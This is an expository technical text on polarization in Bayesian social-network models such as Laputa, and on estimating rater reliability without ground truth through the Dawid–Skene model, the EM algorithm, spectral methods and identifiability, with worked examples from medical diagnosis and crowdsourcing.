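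Groups can split even when their members never learn to distrust each other. *Knowledge through social networks* separates the effect of communication from that of learning trust by giving each agent a "shadow" that receives the same evidence from the world but talks to nobody. A group counted as polarized if, for each answer, at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure of it. No group of shadows with trust fixed at 66% polarized, but some groups of shadows that learned trust did. Communication made polarization more common for both kinds of agent, and the increase was greater in larger networks. Agents with fixed trust can never distrust a neighbour, but a cluster of like-minded neighbours can outweigh the evidence that reaches them from outside.

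### Recycled messages

An agent in Laputa can say yes at every step without having learned anything new, and her neighbours treat each "yes" as fresh evidence. Olsson admitted that this is counterintuitive. He suggested interpreting each message as a new argument for the claim instead of a restated opinion, since new arguments do give people reason to change their minds. But then agents without inquiry need an endless supply of good new arguments for whatever they already believe, even if it is false.

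In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2017) measured how much communication harms a group's inquiry. They simulated groups of 25 agents for 25 steps, 25,000 times, varying the network's density, which is the share of possible links that exist. Groups with no communication gained about five times as much veritistic value as groups in which everyone could hear everyone, whether inquiry was right 55% or 75% of the time on average. If many members start out leaning slightly toward the wrong answer, a dense network spreads their error, and some agents come to distrust their own inquiry, which could have corrected the error.

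Angere and Olsson then tried two rules against recycling. Under the stricter one, an agent could send a message over a link only if her own inquiry had supported it since she last used that link. Under the looser one, supporting messages from other agents also counted, and every agent could state her initial opinion once.

With these rules, communication could improve average accuracy. Under the stricter rule and a high threshold for speaking, adding links never reduced average accuracy. These results contradict a remark in Olsson's 2013 paper that requiring new inquiry seemed to make no significant difference.

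The rules helped majority votes much less. The majority was usually most accurate when nobody communicated, with small exceptions at very high thresholds. The best threshold also depended on the goal, with 0.99 giving the most accurate beliefs and about 0.80 the least polarization. The paper's title advises scientists to publish only what they are practically certain of and to avoid recycling old material. A model whose agents can say only yes or no is limited support for that advice, but the comparison does show that repetition caused much of the harm in the dense networks.

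### Is it better to be overconfident?

Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, asked whether agents do better if they overestimate how reliable their own inquiry is. They simulated agents who didn't communicate, and raised the agents' mean trust in their inquiry above its true reliability.

| True reliability of inquiry | Mean trust in it raised to | Increase in veritistic value |
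|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% |

Vallinder and Olsson explain this with a "spiral of distrust" like the one in run A. A few unlucky results can start such a spiral, but an overconfident agent is less likely to fall into it. The benefit of overconfidence shrinks as inquiry becomes more reliable, which fits their explanation, though they note that it may also shrink because there is less left to gain.

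Veritistic value also rewards overconfidence. Suppose an agent at 50–50 receives a single report from a source that is right 60% of the time. If she trusts it at 60%, her belief in the truth will average 52%. If she trusts it at 70%, the average is 54%. This doubles her gain, even though a single report can't produce a spiral. But her average squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.25. The 70% figure therefore isn't good evidence that overconfidence makes beliefs more accurate in general.

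Overestimating other agents rarely helped, even by this measure. Veritistic value was highest when mean trust in other agents was between 0.5 and 0.6. Vallinder and Olsson attribute this to the agents' random starting beliefs, which made their messages noisy. When every agent began more than 50% confident in the truth, even very high trust in others did no harm.

### Are these agents rational?

Olsson concluded in 2013 that, if Bayesian reasoning is the right standard, "even ideally rational inquirers will predictably polarize or diverge under realistic conditions". In *Answers to 5 Questions in Social Epistemology* (2015), he describes Laputa as primarily a model of how groups *should* reason, so it matters whether its agents reason correctly.

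Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, argue that agents in Laputa are wrong to treat their neighbours' reports as conditionally independent. The assumption would be fair for strangers who had never spoken, but these agents have been influencing each other since the first step. Two neighbours may say yes because of the same piece of evidence, which an agent then counts twice. As agents come to trust only those who agree with them, they form isolated communities that keep reaffirming the same beliefs and lose track of the evidence. Vallinder and Olsson concede that the independence assumption is more plausible as a description of how people reason than as a standard for how they should reason.

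The one-at-a-time shortcut is a separate mistake, and it accounts for all of the rise to 97% in the case of the agent with two neighbours. If she knew that all eight messages reported new, independent observations and conditioned on them jointly, she would still be at 70%, because four "yes" reports from one source exactly balance four "no" reports from another that she trusted equally at the start.

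The claim that polarization is predictable raises another problem. A Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. If she knows that a discussion will leave her nearly certain of a claim, whether or not it is true, she should be nearly certain already. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* argues that standard Bayesian models can explain lasting disagreement, but not polarization that people can foresee. Dorst thinks polarization may still have rational causes, but not standard Bayesian ones. Olsson's agents could avoid this objection if they didn't know how their group worked, but then they would hardly be *ideal* reasoners about the messages they receive from it.

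Pallavicini and colleagues instead attribute the problem to Laputa's agents ignoring "higher-order evidence" when they communicate. They argue that disagreement with someone as careful as you is such evidence, and should lower your trust in both your own inquiry and that person's.

Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, replies that groups polarize even when nobody inquires, so a rule about trust in inquiry can't prevent polarization. This seems to rule out the proposed remedy, at least as a general one.

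He answers the charge of double-counting by citing a test that Pallavicini and colleagues ran themselves. They stopped agents from repeating a message without new inquiry in between, and the groups still reached maximal polarization within 30 steps. But that test removes only one kind of double-counting. Hearers still treat two neighbours as independent when both rely on the same evidence, and they still update one step at a time. Angere and Olsson call their own rules partial fixes. One reason is that, under the looser rule, three agents in a circle can keep strengthening each other's beliefs.

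### Which results survive

According to Olsson, polarization arises in the model because agents judge sources by their own expectations and allow that a source may be systematically wrong. In his example, Mary is 75% confident in a claim and John 25%. Mary's mean trust in a source is 0.54, and John's is 0.46. When the source says the claim is true, Mary's confidence rises to 78% and John's falls to 22%.

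Neither criticism affects this result, since a single message involves no repetition and no shortcut. If the source kept reporting "yes" from independent observations indefinitely, and both conditioned on all the reports jointly, Mary would approach 99.4% and John 0.6%. These limits are for trust densities that are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in Olsson's example. So the same evidence can move two people apart when they start with different opinions about a source, even if both reason correctly.

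In another version of Olsson's example, John and Mary both give the source a mean trust of exactly 0.5. In Laputa, their beliefs about the claim start to diverge at the second message and end up near certainty on opposite sides. Correct reasoners would not diverge. Their trust densities are symmetrical about 0.5, so any series of reports is equally probable whether the claim is true or false and gives them no reason to change their belief in it.

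Olsson adds that polarization can accompany a gain in accuracy, measured by veritistic value, the average belief in the truth. If John starts at 10% and Mary at 75%, they still end near 0 and 100%, but their average rises from 42.5% to 50%. In one typical simulation, the average rose by 0.12 while polarization rose by 0.26. By squared error, though, John and Mary become less accurate on average, going from 0.44 to 0.50, because John becomes nearly certain of a falsehood.

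Polarization can also arise without distrust or double-counting. Assaad and Hahn used a different simulation, NormAN, in which 50 agents exchange labelled pieces of evidence instead of opinions. The agents all start 50% confident in a claim, interpret evidence in the same way, reason correctly from what they have, and never count a piece twice. Ten pieces circulate, some favouring the claim and others opposing it. When agents shared pieces at random, or mostly the latest they had received, everyone reached the same belief in every run. When they shared only the strongest evidence for their current view, groups in sparse networks polarized because some evidence never reached everyone.

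Correct reasoning from opinions alone may not be possible in a network. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) argue that current Bayesian networks, the standard tool for representing how variables depend on each other, cannot represent the dependencies in even a small social network. They regard this as a limit on what the tool can express, not just a lack of computing power. Agents who can't do the full calculation have to approximate, and assuming independence is a natural way to do so. That may excuse Laputa's agents for assuming independence, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty they reach by repeating themselves.

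## Many raters and many items: the Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene analysed the ratings of five anaesthetists who read the same forms on 45 patients and put each patient in one of four classes of fitness for surgery. The first anaesthetist read the forms three times, several weeks apart, and rated 13 patients inconsistently. All seven ratings agreed for only 16 patients. Nobody knew the patients' true classes, so there was no direct way to tell who was making the mistakes.

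The witness models mostly deal with one claim. Here the same raters judged all 45 patients, so each rater has a record. A rater who often disagrees with the others is probably less accurate, which affects how much to believe that rater about each patient.

### Hidden answers and confusion matrices

The model assumes that every item has one correct answer, which belongs to one of *K* classes. The share of items in class *k* is π*ₖ*. Each rater *j* has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability θ*ₖₗ* that the rater answers *l* when the correct answer is *k*. The diagonal contains the probabilities of a correct answer. A rater's reliability is therefore a table instead of one number. Olsson's single scale could not represent the meteorologist who forecasts rain every day. Here his matrix has two identical rows, because he says "rain" with probability 1 whether it rains or not.

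The model also assumes conditional independence, and it assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item in a class. To find the probability of the reports on one item, take each possible answer in turn, multiply its frequency by the probability that each rater would report as they did, and add up the results. Multiplying over all items gives the likelihood, where *yᵢⱼ* is rater *j*'s answer on item *i*:

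$$P(\text{all reports})=\prod_{i}\;\sum_{k}\;\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

Unlike the witness models, Dawid and Skene's method uses no prior for reliability. It estimates the class frequencies and confusion matrices by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the reports most probable.

The correct answers and the raters' error rates are both unknown, but each can be estimated from the other. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts with a guess at the answers and estimates each rater's error rates by counting their errors against that guess. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probable answers from those error rates, and repeats the two steps until neither the answers nor the error rates change.

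### Alternating between answers and error rates

The E-step treats the current error rates as correct and calculates the probability *q* of each answer to each item:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m}\pi_m\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}$$

Suppose yes and no are equally common. A rater with 90% accuracy says yes, and two raters with 60% accuracy say no. These reports have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The posterior probability of yes is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the raters said no. The accurate rater's report multiplies the odds of yes by 9, and each of the others divides them by 1.5, so her report would outweigh five such reports but not six.

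Someone with ground truth for past items would use the same formula but count the error rates from those items. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) therefore treats Dawid and Skene's method as an approximation to the best possible rule. The formula also gives no weight to raters who don't try. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a rater who says yes 90% of the time whatever the truth leaves the odds unchanged.

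The M-step goes the other way. It treats the posteriors as fractional answers and counts each rater's errors against them:

$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,[\,y_{ij}=l\,]}{\sum_i q_{ik}}\qquad \pi_k=\text{average of } q_{ik}\text{ over all items}$$

The square bracket is 1 if rater *j* answered *l* on item *i* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the posteriors for yes on four items are 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and a rater answered no, yes, no and yes. The expected number of correct answers is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.4 out of 4, an accuracy of 0.6. For a confusion matrix, we count each true class separately. The rater answered yes on 1.5 of the 2.6 expected yeses (58%) and no on 0.9 of the 1.4 expected noes (64%).

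This procedure can reach answers that differ from the majority vote. Suppose the three raters from the E-step example, each with a single accuracy, label a very large number of items, and EM starts by taking the majority vote as correct. The accurate rater agrees with the majority on 82% of items and each weaker rater on 76%. Further rounds widen this small difference.

| | Accurate rater | Each weaker rater | Probability that the accurate rater is right when both others disagree |
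|---|---|---|---|
| Majority taken as correct | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| After 1 round | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| After 3 rounds | 77% | 66% | 48% |
| After 5 rounds | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| True values | 90% | 60% | 80% |

After five rounds, EM starts to choose the accurate rater's answer even when the other two both disagree with it. Its answers are then right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for the majority vote. EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as a "slow but sure" method, takes hundreds more rounds to bring the estimated accuracies close to the true ones, because two raters who barely beat guessing provide little to compare the accurate one with.

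Like the agents in Laputa, EM estimates each rater's reliability by how well their reports agree with the current estimate of the truth. It is safer in one respect, because every round starts again from the same reports and counts each one once.

### Where EM can go wrong

EM guarantees only that no round makes the reports less probable. It stops once small changes can't improve its solution, even if a quite different solution is better. The anaesthetists' data contain an example.

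Dawid and Skene's method assigns 18 of the patients to class 1, 19 to class 2, five to class 3 and three to class 4. For 42 patients, the assigned class is the most common rating, and for one it breaks a tie. The method puts the other two patients in class 4, although one received five 3s and two 4s, and the other received four 3s and three 4s.

The reason is the second anaesthetist, who rated exactly three patients 4, including these two. If all three belong in class 4, this anaesthetist never gave a 4 to a class 3 patient. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates the probability of that mistake as zero, so a single 4 from this rater rules out class 3, whatever ratings the other four anaesthetists gave. The estimate is based on only five class 3 patients, which is very little evidence that the mistake is impossible. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical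 Ratings*, note that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper, and that these are usually implausible.

Now suppose EM starts by treating each patient's most common rating as certain. Only one patient, whom everyone rated 4, starts in class 4. The M-step therefore estimates that every anaesthetist always rates class 4 patients 4. The two disputed patients each received some 3s, so their probability of being in class 4 is zero in this and every later round. EM stays at this solution, although the ratings are less than a tenth as probable under it as under the first.

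It reaches the better solution if it starts from vote shares, which give the first disputed patient a probability of 5/7 for class 3 and 2/7 for class 4. So even two ways of starting from the votes can lead to different answers.

Votes are still the usual starting point for EM. They are easy to compute and a fair first guess if most raters do better than chance. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, started from the majority opinion in a medical example and found that three iterations were typically enough. As a further precaution, one can run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

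### Starting from rates of agreement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, found a starting point that comes with a guarantee. The idea is easiest to see for yes-or-no questions with one accuracy per rater. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the amount by which their rate of agreement exceeds 50% is

$$c_{ab}=2\left(p_a-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_b-\tfrac12\right)$$

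where *p* is a rater's accuracy. Three raters give three such equations, and solving them for the first rater gives

$$p_1=\tfrac12+\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{2\,c_{23}}}$$

In the earlier example, the accurate rater agrees with each of the other two on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. These rates exceed 0.5 by 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02, so the formula gives the accurate rater an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.4, or 90%, without any rounds of EM. Taking the positive root assumes that the raters do better than guessing on average.

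The calculation needs rates of agreement, which a single claim can't provide. Two witnesses either agree on it or they don't, so the hearer's trust has to rest on a prior. With thousands of items, the rates of agreement can replace that prior, but they have to be accurate. With 100 items, chance alone moves a rate by about 5 percentage points, enough to hide the 2-point excess between the two weaker raters. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by judging each rater against the pair of other raters whose agreement is furthest from chance.

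Agreement between pairs of raters isn't enough to estimate full confusion matrices. Zhang and colleagues divide the raters into three groups, average the labels within each group, and record how often every combination of answers occurs across two groups and across all three. A matrix calculation then separates these frequencies into one component for each class. The calculation doesn't show which component belongs to which class, so Zhang and colleagues assume that, on average, the raters in each group give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

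They proved that with enough raters and items, a single round of EM from this starting point will very probably label every item correctly. The number of items the proof requires grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so going from two classes to five multiplies it by almost 100. In practice the method seems to need far fewer. They tested it on five real datasets with known correct answers. The table gives the percentage of items each method mislabelled.

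| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from agreement rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Quality of documents | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

The starting point made hardly any difference, and for two tasks the majority start was slightly better. The new start is mainly useful for explaining why EM can work at all.

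### What the variants change

The simplest variant, often called the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy, so it has far fewer quantities to estimate. With four classes, each rater's confusion matrix has 12 free entries, and most of the anaesthetists supplied only 45 ratings for estimating them. But a single accuracy can't represent a rater's tendency to favour one answer. If the solution above is right, the second anaesthetist rated only 63% of the class 2 patients correctly and gave nearly all the rest of them a 3, so a 3 from this rater is weaker evidence than a 2.

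Another remedy for sparse data is to add the priors that Dawid and Skene left out. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software behaves roughly as if every rater had already rated eight items from each class and got 60% of them right. This would raise the second anaesthetist's estimated chance of rating a class 3 patient as a 4 from zero to about 8%, so a single rating could no longer outweigh all the others.

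A hierarchical version estimates the prior from the accuracy of raters in general, and pulls its estimates for raters with few labels towards that level. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) combined such priors with gold items, whose correct answers are known.

Other variants drop the assumption that all items in a class are equally hard. *Whose Vote Should Count More* introduced GLAD, a model in which a rater labels an item correctly with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's skill and 1/β is the item's difficulty. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time on an item four times as difficult. EM estimates the skills, the difficulties and the answers together.

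*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) provides evidence that item difficulty matters. It tested whether fitted models could reproduce the patterns in real ratings, using dentists' readings of X-rays and judgments about whether one sentence implies another. Dawid and Skene's model failed the tests, and a model that allowed for differences between items passed.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added a classifier, which predicts the answer from the item itself. They wanted to train software to recognize cancer in medical images, where radiologists often disagreed and only a biopsy could settle the diagnosis. In their E-step, the classifier's prediction for each image replaces the overall class frequency. The M-step then retrains the classifier on the posteriors. An image with a 0.8 posterior probability of cancer is used as a "cancer"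 example with weight 0.8 and a "no cancer" example with weight 0.2.

The classifier's prediction can change which answer is more probable. In the E-step example, one accurate rater outvoted two weaker ones and the posterior for yes was 80%. If the classifier had given that item only a 10% chance of being a yes, the posterior would have been 31%. Using the classifier helps when items have few labels, but mistakes it has learned can also affect the estimates of the raters' accuracy.

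### When the model beats a majority vote

*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) compares majority voting with the best possible rule for yes-or-no questions, assuming each rater has a single accuracy. With either rule, the error rate falls exponentially as raters are added, but more slowly with majority voting unless all the raters are equally accurate. If half the raters are 90% accurate and half are 60% accurate, the paper's formulas imply that majority voting needs about 1.6 times as many raters as the best rule to reach the same very low error rate. Estimated accuracies work as well as known ones in the long run if the estimates are good enough.

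*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with a majority vote in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method labelled six to seven percentage points more items correctly. Some of the simulated raters were adversarial, and without them the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to ordinary labelling, since Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of adversarial raters in their own data. The simulated raters also voted independently, as the model assumes, but real raters may not.

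The gain rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Suppose ten raters each recognize a yes only 40% of the time but recognize a no 95% of the time. If four of them say yes, the majority verdict is no. But four false alarms out of ten would be very unlikely, so if yes and no are equally common, the odds are about 260 to 1 that the answer is yes. Adding more raters of this kind makes a majority vote worse, because it becomes more likely to miss the positives. Something similar may have happened with the bird species, where the majority was wrong on 24% of items despite 39 labels for each.

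The case for majority voting is strongest when all the raters are good. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) presents a protocol that combines labels from eleven language models by majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which voting did better than Dawid and Skene's model or GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters, because the more complex models fitted noise. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, since when raters are nearly equal, weighting them correctly gains almost nothing and weighting them by noisy estimates can do harm. But one of the cited studies, by Silviu Paun and colleagues, also introduced a hierarchical version of Dawid and Skene's model, and Pullin and colleagues report that it generally predicts better than the original. So the noise may be a reason to use priors, and not necessarily to go back to voting.

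The model can also be useful when it changes no labels. In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Given the estimated error rates, the most probable diagnosis for every man is the one most of the radiologists gave. But the probability of thickening depends on which radiologist reports it. It is 27% if only the first does and 6% if only the second does.

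The estimates of the radiologists' accuracy change too. Judged by the majority opinion, they missed between 15% and 25% of cases. The model estimates that they missed between 24% and 36%. Its estimates are higher because, at those rates, one radiologist or none would have spotted the thickening in about a fifth of the men who had it, and the majority would have counted those men as healthy. The model's estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition.

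## When the reports determine the answer, and when they cannot

Walter and Irwig estimated how often three radiologists missed a thickened membrane on men's X-rays, without an independent diagnosis for any of the men. With only two radiologists, they could not have made this estimate from the reports alone, however many men were X-rayed.

An unknown is identifiable if the exact distribution of the reports is compatible with only one value of it. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, describe this as the question of whether someone who knew exactly how often every combination of answers occurs could work out the raters' error rates. If they couldn't, labelling more items won't help. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, point out that with a single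 imperfect test, even an infinite sample is sometimes not enough.

### Counting the unknowns

For yes-or-no items, one unknown is the base rate of yeses. Each rater adds two more, because a rater may be better at recognizing a yes than a no. With *m* raters, there are therefore 2*m* + 1 unknowns. The raters can give 2*ᵐ* combinations of answers to each item. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, so only 2*ᵐ* − 1 of them are independent.

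| Raters | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that each unknown generally uses up one frequency. Three raters are therefore the minimum for a single set of items, but they leave no frequencies over, so the data can hardly test the model's assumptions. Four raters leave six frequencies for testing them.

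*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) gives an example of why the reports of two classifiers are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Classifiers A and B label 150 items. Both say yes to 40 and no to 100, A alone says yes to 3, and B alone says yes to 7. If A is always right, 29% of the items are yeses, and B recognizes 93% of the yeses and 93% of the noes. If B is always right, 31% are yeses, and A recognizes 85% of the yeses and 97% of the noes. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, and so do infinitely many others in which both classifiers make mistakes. Evans gets a single estimate by adding priors based on how the classifiers performed on earlier, labelled data.

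### Two tests in two populations

Another way to get enough frequencies is to use the same two raters on a second set of items with a different base rate. Hui and Walter (1980) proposed this for medicine in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, because a new test often has only one established test to compare it with. Two tests used on two populations give six frequencies, three from each population, which matches the six unknowns: two base rates and four error rates.

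This works only if the tests are conditionally independent, if each has the same error rates in both populations, and if the base rates differ. Without constant error rates, each new population would add five unknowns but only three frequencies, so adding populations would never help. If the base rates were equal, the second population would give the same three frequencies as the first. The method can also perform very poorly when the base rates are similar, according to Lewis and Torgerson.

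Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

Hardly anyone in the school district had tuberculosis, so when only one test was positive, that result was usually a false alarm. Most people in the sanatorium had it, so when only one test was positive, the other had usually missed a case. The method estimates that 2.7% of people in the school district and 72% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. It also estimates that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 0.7%, while the Tine test missed 3.1% and had a false alarm rate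 of 1.6%.

The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. This is encouraging, but it doesn't check the false alarm rates, and some of these patients may have been in the original data.

Meeting one of these requirements can also make another harder to meet. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, for example on which other infections people have been exposed to. Populations that differ more in how common the disease is are likely to differ more in other ways, which makes it less safe to assume that the test's error rates are the same in both.

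The design is still in use. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* applies it to a bacterial culture and a DNA test for an infection of livestock. It divides slaughtered cattle and buffaloes into four populations, by species and by the result of an earlier blood test. If each test's error rates are the same in all four populations, there are eight unknowns (four infection rates and four error rates) and twelve frequencies. With only one test, no number of populations is enough, because there are always two more unknowns than frequencies.

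### Solving for three raters

The calculation behind Zhang and colleagues' starting point for EM is easier to follow in simpler notation. Suppose that yes and no are equally common and that each rater has a single accuracy, *p*. Let *q* = 2*p* − 1, so that *q* is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one who is always wrong. Let *C* be the rate at which two raters agree minus the rate at which they disagree, which equals the product of their *q*s. Three raters give three such products, and combining them isolates each rater:

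$$\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}=\frac{q_1q_2\cdot q_1q_3}{q_2q_3}=q_1^2$$

Suppose the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, so *q* is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The raters then agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of items, which gives *C*₁₂ = 0.48, *C*₁₃ = 0.16 and *C*₂₃ = 0.12. For the first rater, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation for the other two raters gives 0.6 and 0.2.

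A similar method recovers all seven unknowns when the base rate is unknown and raters have different accuracies on yeses and noes. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use each rater's rate of saying yes, the covariance of each pair of raters, and the covariance of all three. (The covariance measures how far answers vary together, beyond what the raters' separate rates of saying yes would produce.) With yes coded as 1 and no as −1, let *d* be the share of true yeses minus the share of true noes, and let *q* now be a rater's accuracy on yeses plus its accuracy on noes, minus 1. Then

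$$R_{ij}=(1-d^2)\,q_iq_j\qquad T_{123}=-2d\,(1-d^2)\,q_1q_2q_3\qquad \frac{T_{123}^2}{R_{12}R_{13}R_{23}}=\frac{4d^2}{1-d^2}$$

where *R* is the covariance of a pair and *T* that of all three. The last equation gives the size of *d*. If the ratio is 2.25, for instance, *d* is 0.6 or −0.6, so the base rate is 80% or 20%. The pair covariances then give the *q*s, and each rater's rate of saying yes shows how its accuracy divides between yeses and noes.

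*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the three-rater formula in software that labels training data for machine learning. The raters can be crude automatic rules, such as one that searches a news programme's captions for a politician's name. Each rule belongs to many trios, so the software takes the mean or median of the resulting estimates. Because it only has to solve short equations, it estimated the rules' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier methods.

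### When a rater is close to guessing

The formula divides by *C*₂₃, which is small if rater 2 or rater 3 is near chance. A *C* near zero has a standard error of about 0.03 when measured over 1,000 items. If *C*₂₃ were measured as 0.09 instead of 0.12, the estimated accuracy of the 90% rater would be 96%, and at 0.15 it would be 86%.

If the weakest rater were right only 51% of the time, *C*₂₃ would be 0.012, far smaller than the error in measuring it. The estimate could then exceed 100%, or the formula could require the square root of a negative number. If the weakest rater were right exactly 50% of the time, the formula would become zero divided by zero. The reports would then determine only the product *q*₁*q*₂ = 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or 74% and 100% equally well.

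Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many items this requires. For each rater, find the pair of *other* raters with the largest *C*, ignoring its sign. Let *c* be the smallest of these values, which belongs to the rater who is hardest to judge. If each rater labels a random fraction *f* of the items, then estimating the size of every *q* to within ε takes a number of items proportional to

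$$\frac{1}{f^2c^2\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. They proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, and that their own, which applies the three-rater formula using the best available pair, comes close to the limit.

In the example, *c* is 0.12, because the accurate rater can be judged only against the other two. Reducing the weakest rater's accuracy from 60% to 55% would halve *c* and quadruple the number of items needed, and reducing it to 51% would multiply that number by 100. Adding a fourth rater who is right 80% of the time would raise *c* to 0.36 and cut the number to a ninth of the original. The factor *f*² appears because two raters' agreement can be measured only on items both have labelled. If each labels a quarter of the items, they share a sixteenth of them.

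On real data, Bonald and Combes's method mislabelled 3% of search results, compared with 14% for a majority vote. But when raters judged whether one sentence implied another, the method mislabelled 38% of items, compared with 10% for the majority vote. Identifiability guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data from raters who behave as the model assumes.

### The mirror solution

The three-rater formula gives *q*₁², so *q*₁ could be 0.8 or −0.8. Since all three *C*s in the example are positive, the raters' *q*s must have the same sign. The accuracies are therefore either 90%, 80% and 60%, or 10%, 20% and 40%.

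The reports fit both solutions equally well. Suppose the first two raters say yes to an item and the third says no. The answer is yes with probability 96% if the raters are competent, and no with probability 96% if they are anti-reliable. The two solutions are related by label swapping, which exchanges the names of the hidden answers and reverses every rater's reliability but leaves the predicted reports unchanged. As with the urn, more data of the same kind would not help, nor would more raters of unknown quality.

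The tuberculosis data also have a mirror solution, in which 97% of the people tested in the school district had tuberculosis but only 28% of those in the sanatorium did, and both tests were wrong at least 96% of the time. This solution fits the table exactly as well as Hui and Walter's. They rejected it because an established test that was wrong so often would have no practical value.

We therefore can't tell from the reports alone whether the majority is competent or deceived. We can still infer which raters tend to agree with each other, how strongly, and how the items probably divide into two groups, but not which group contains the items whose true answer is yes.

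### More than two possible answers

With *K* classes there are *K*! ways to name them, so there are 24 ways to name the anaesthetists' four classes of patient. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a condition under which reports from three raters are enough to determine a model's parameters, apart from which name belongs to which class. Allman and colleagues show how to apply the theorem to models like Dawid and Skene's.

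The condition concerns the rows of each rater's confusion matrix, one for each true class. The matrix's Kruskal rank, *I*, is the largest number such that *every* set of *I* rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every class occurs and

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ \ge\ 2K+2$$

then the reports determine the class frequencies and all three confusion matrices, up to the names of the classes.

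For two classes the right side is 6 and no rank can exceed 2, so all three raters must be informative, as in the three-rater formula. For four classes the right side is 10. Three raters who respond differently enough to each class have ranks of 4, which add up to 12, so one rater's rank can be as low as 2. But a rater who treats classes 3 and 4 identically has two identical rows and a Kruskal rank of only 1, however well that rater recognizes the other classes. If the other two raters have ranks of 4, the total is 9, and the theorem does not guarantee a unique solution.

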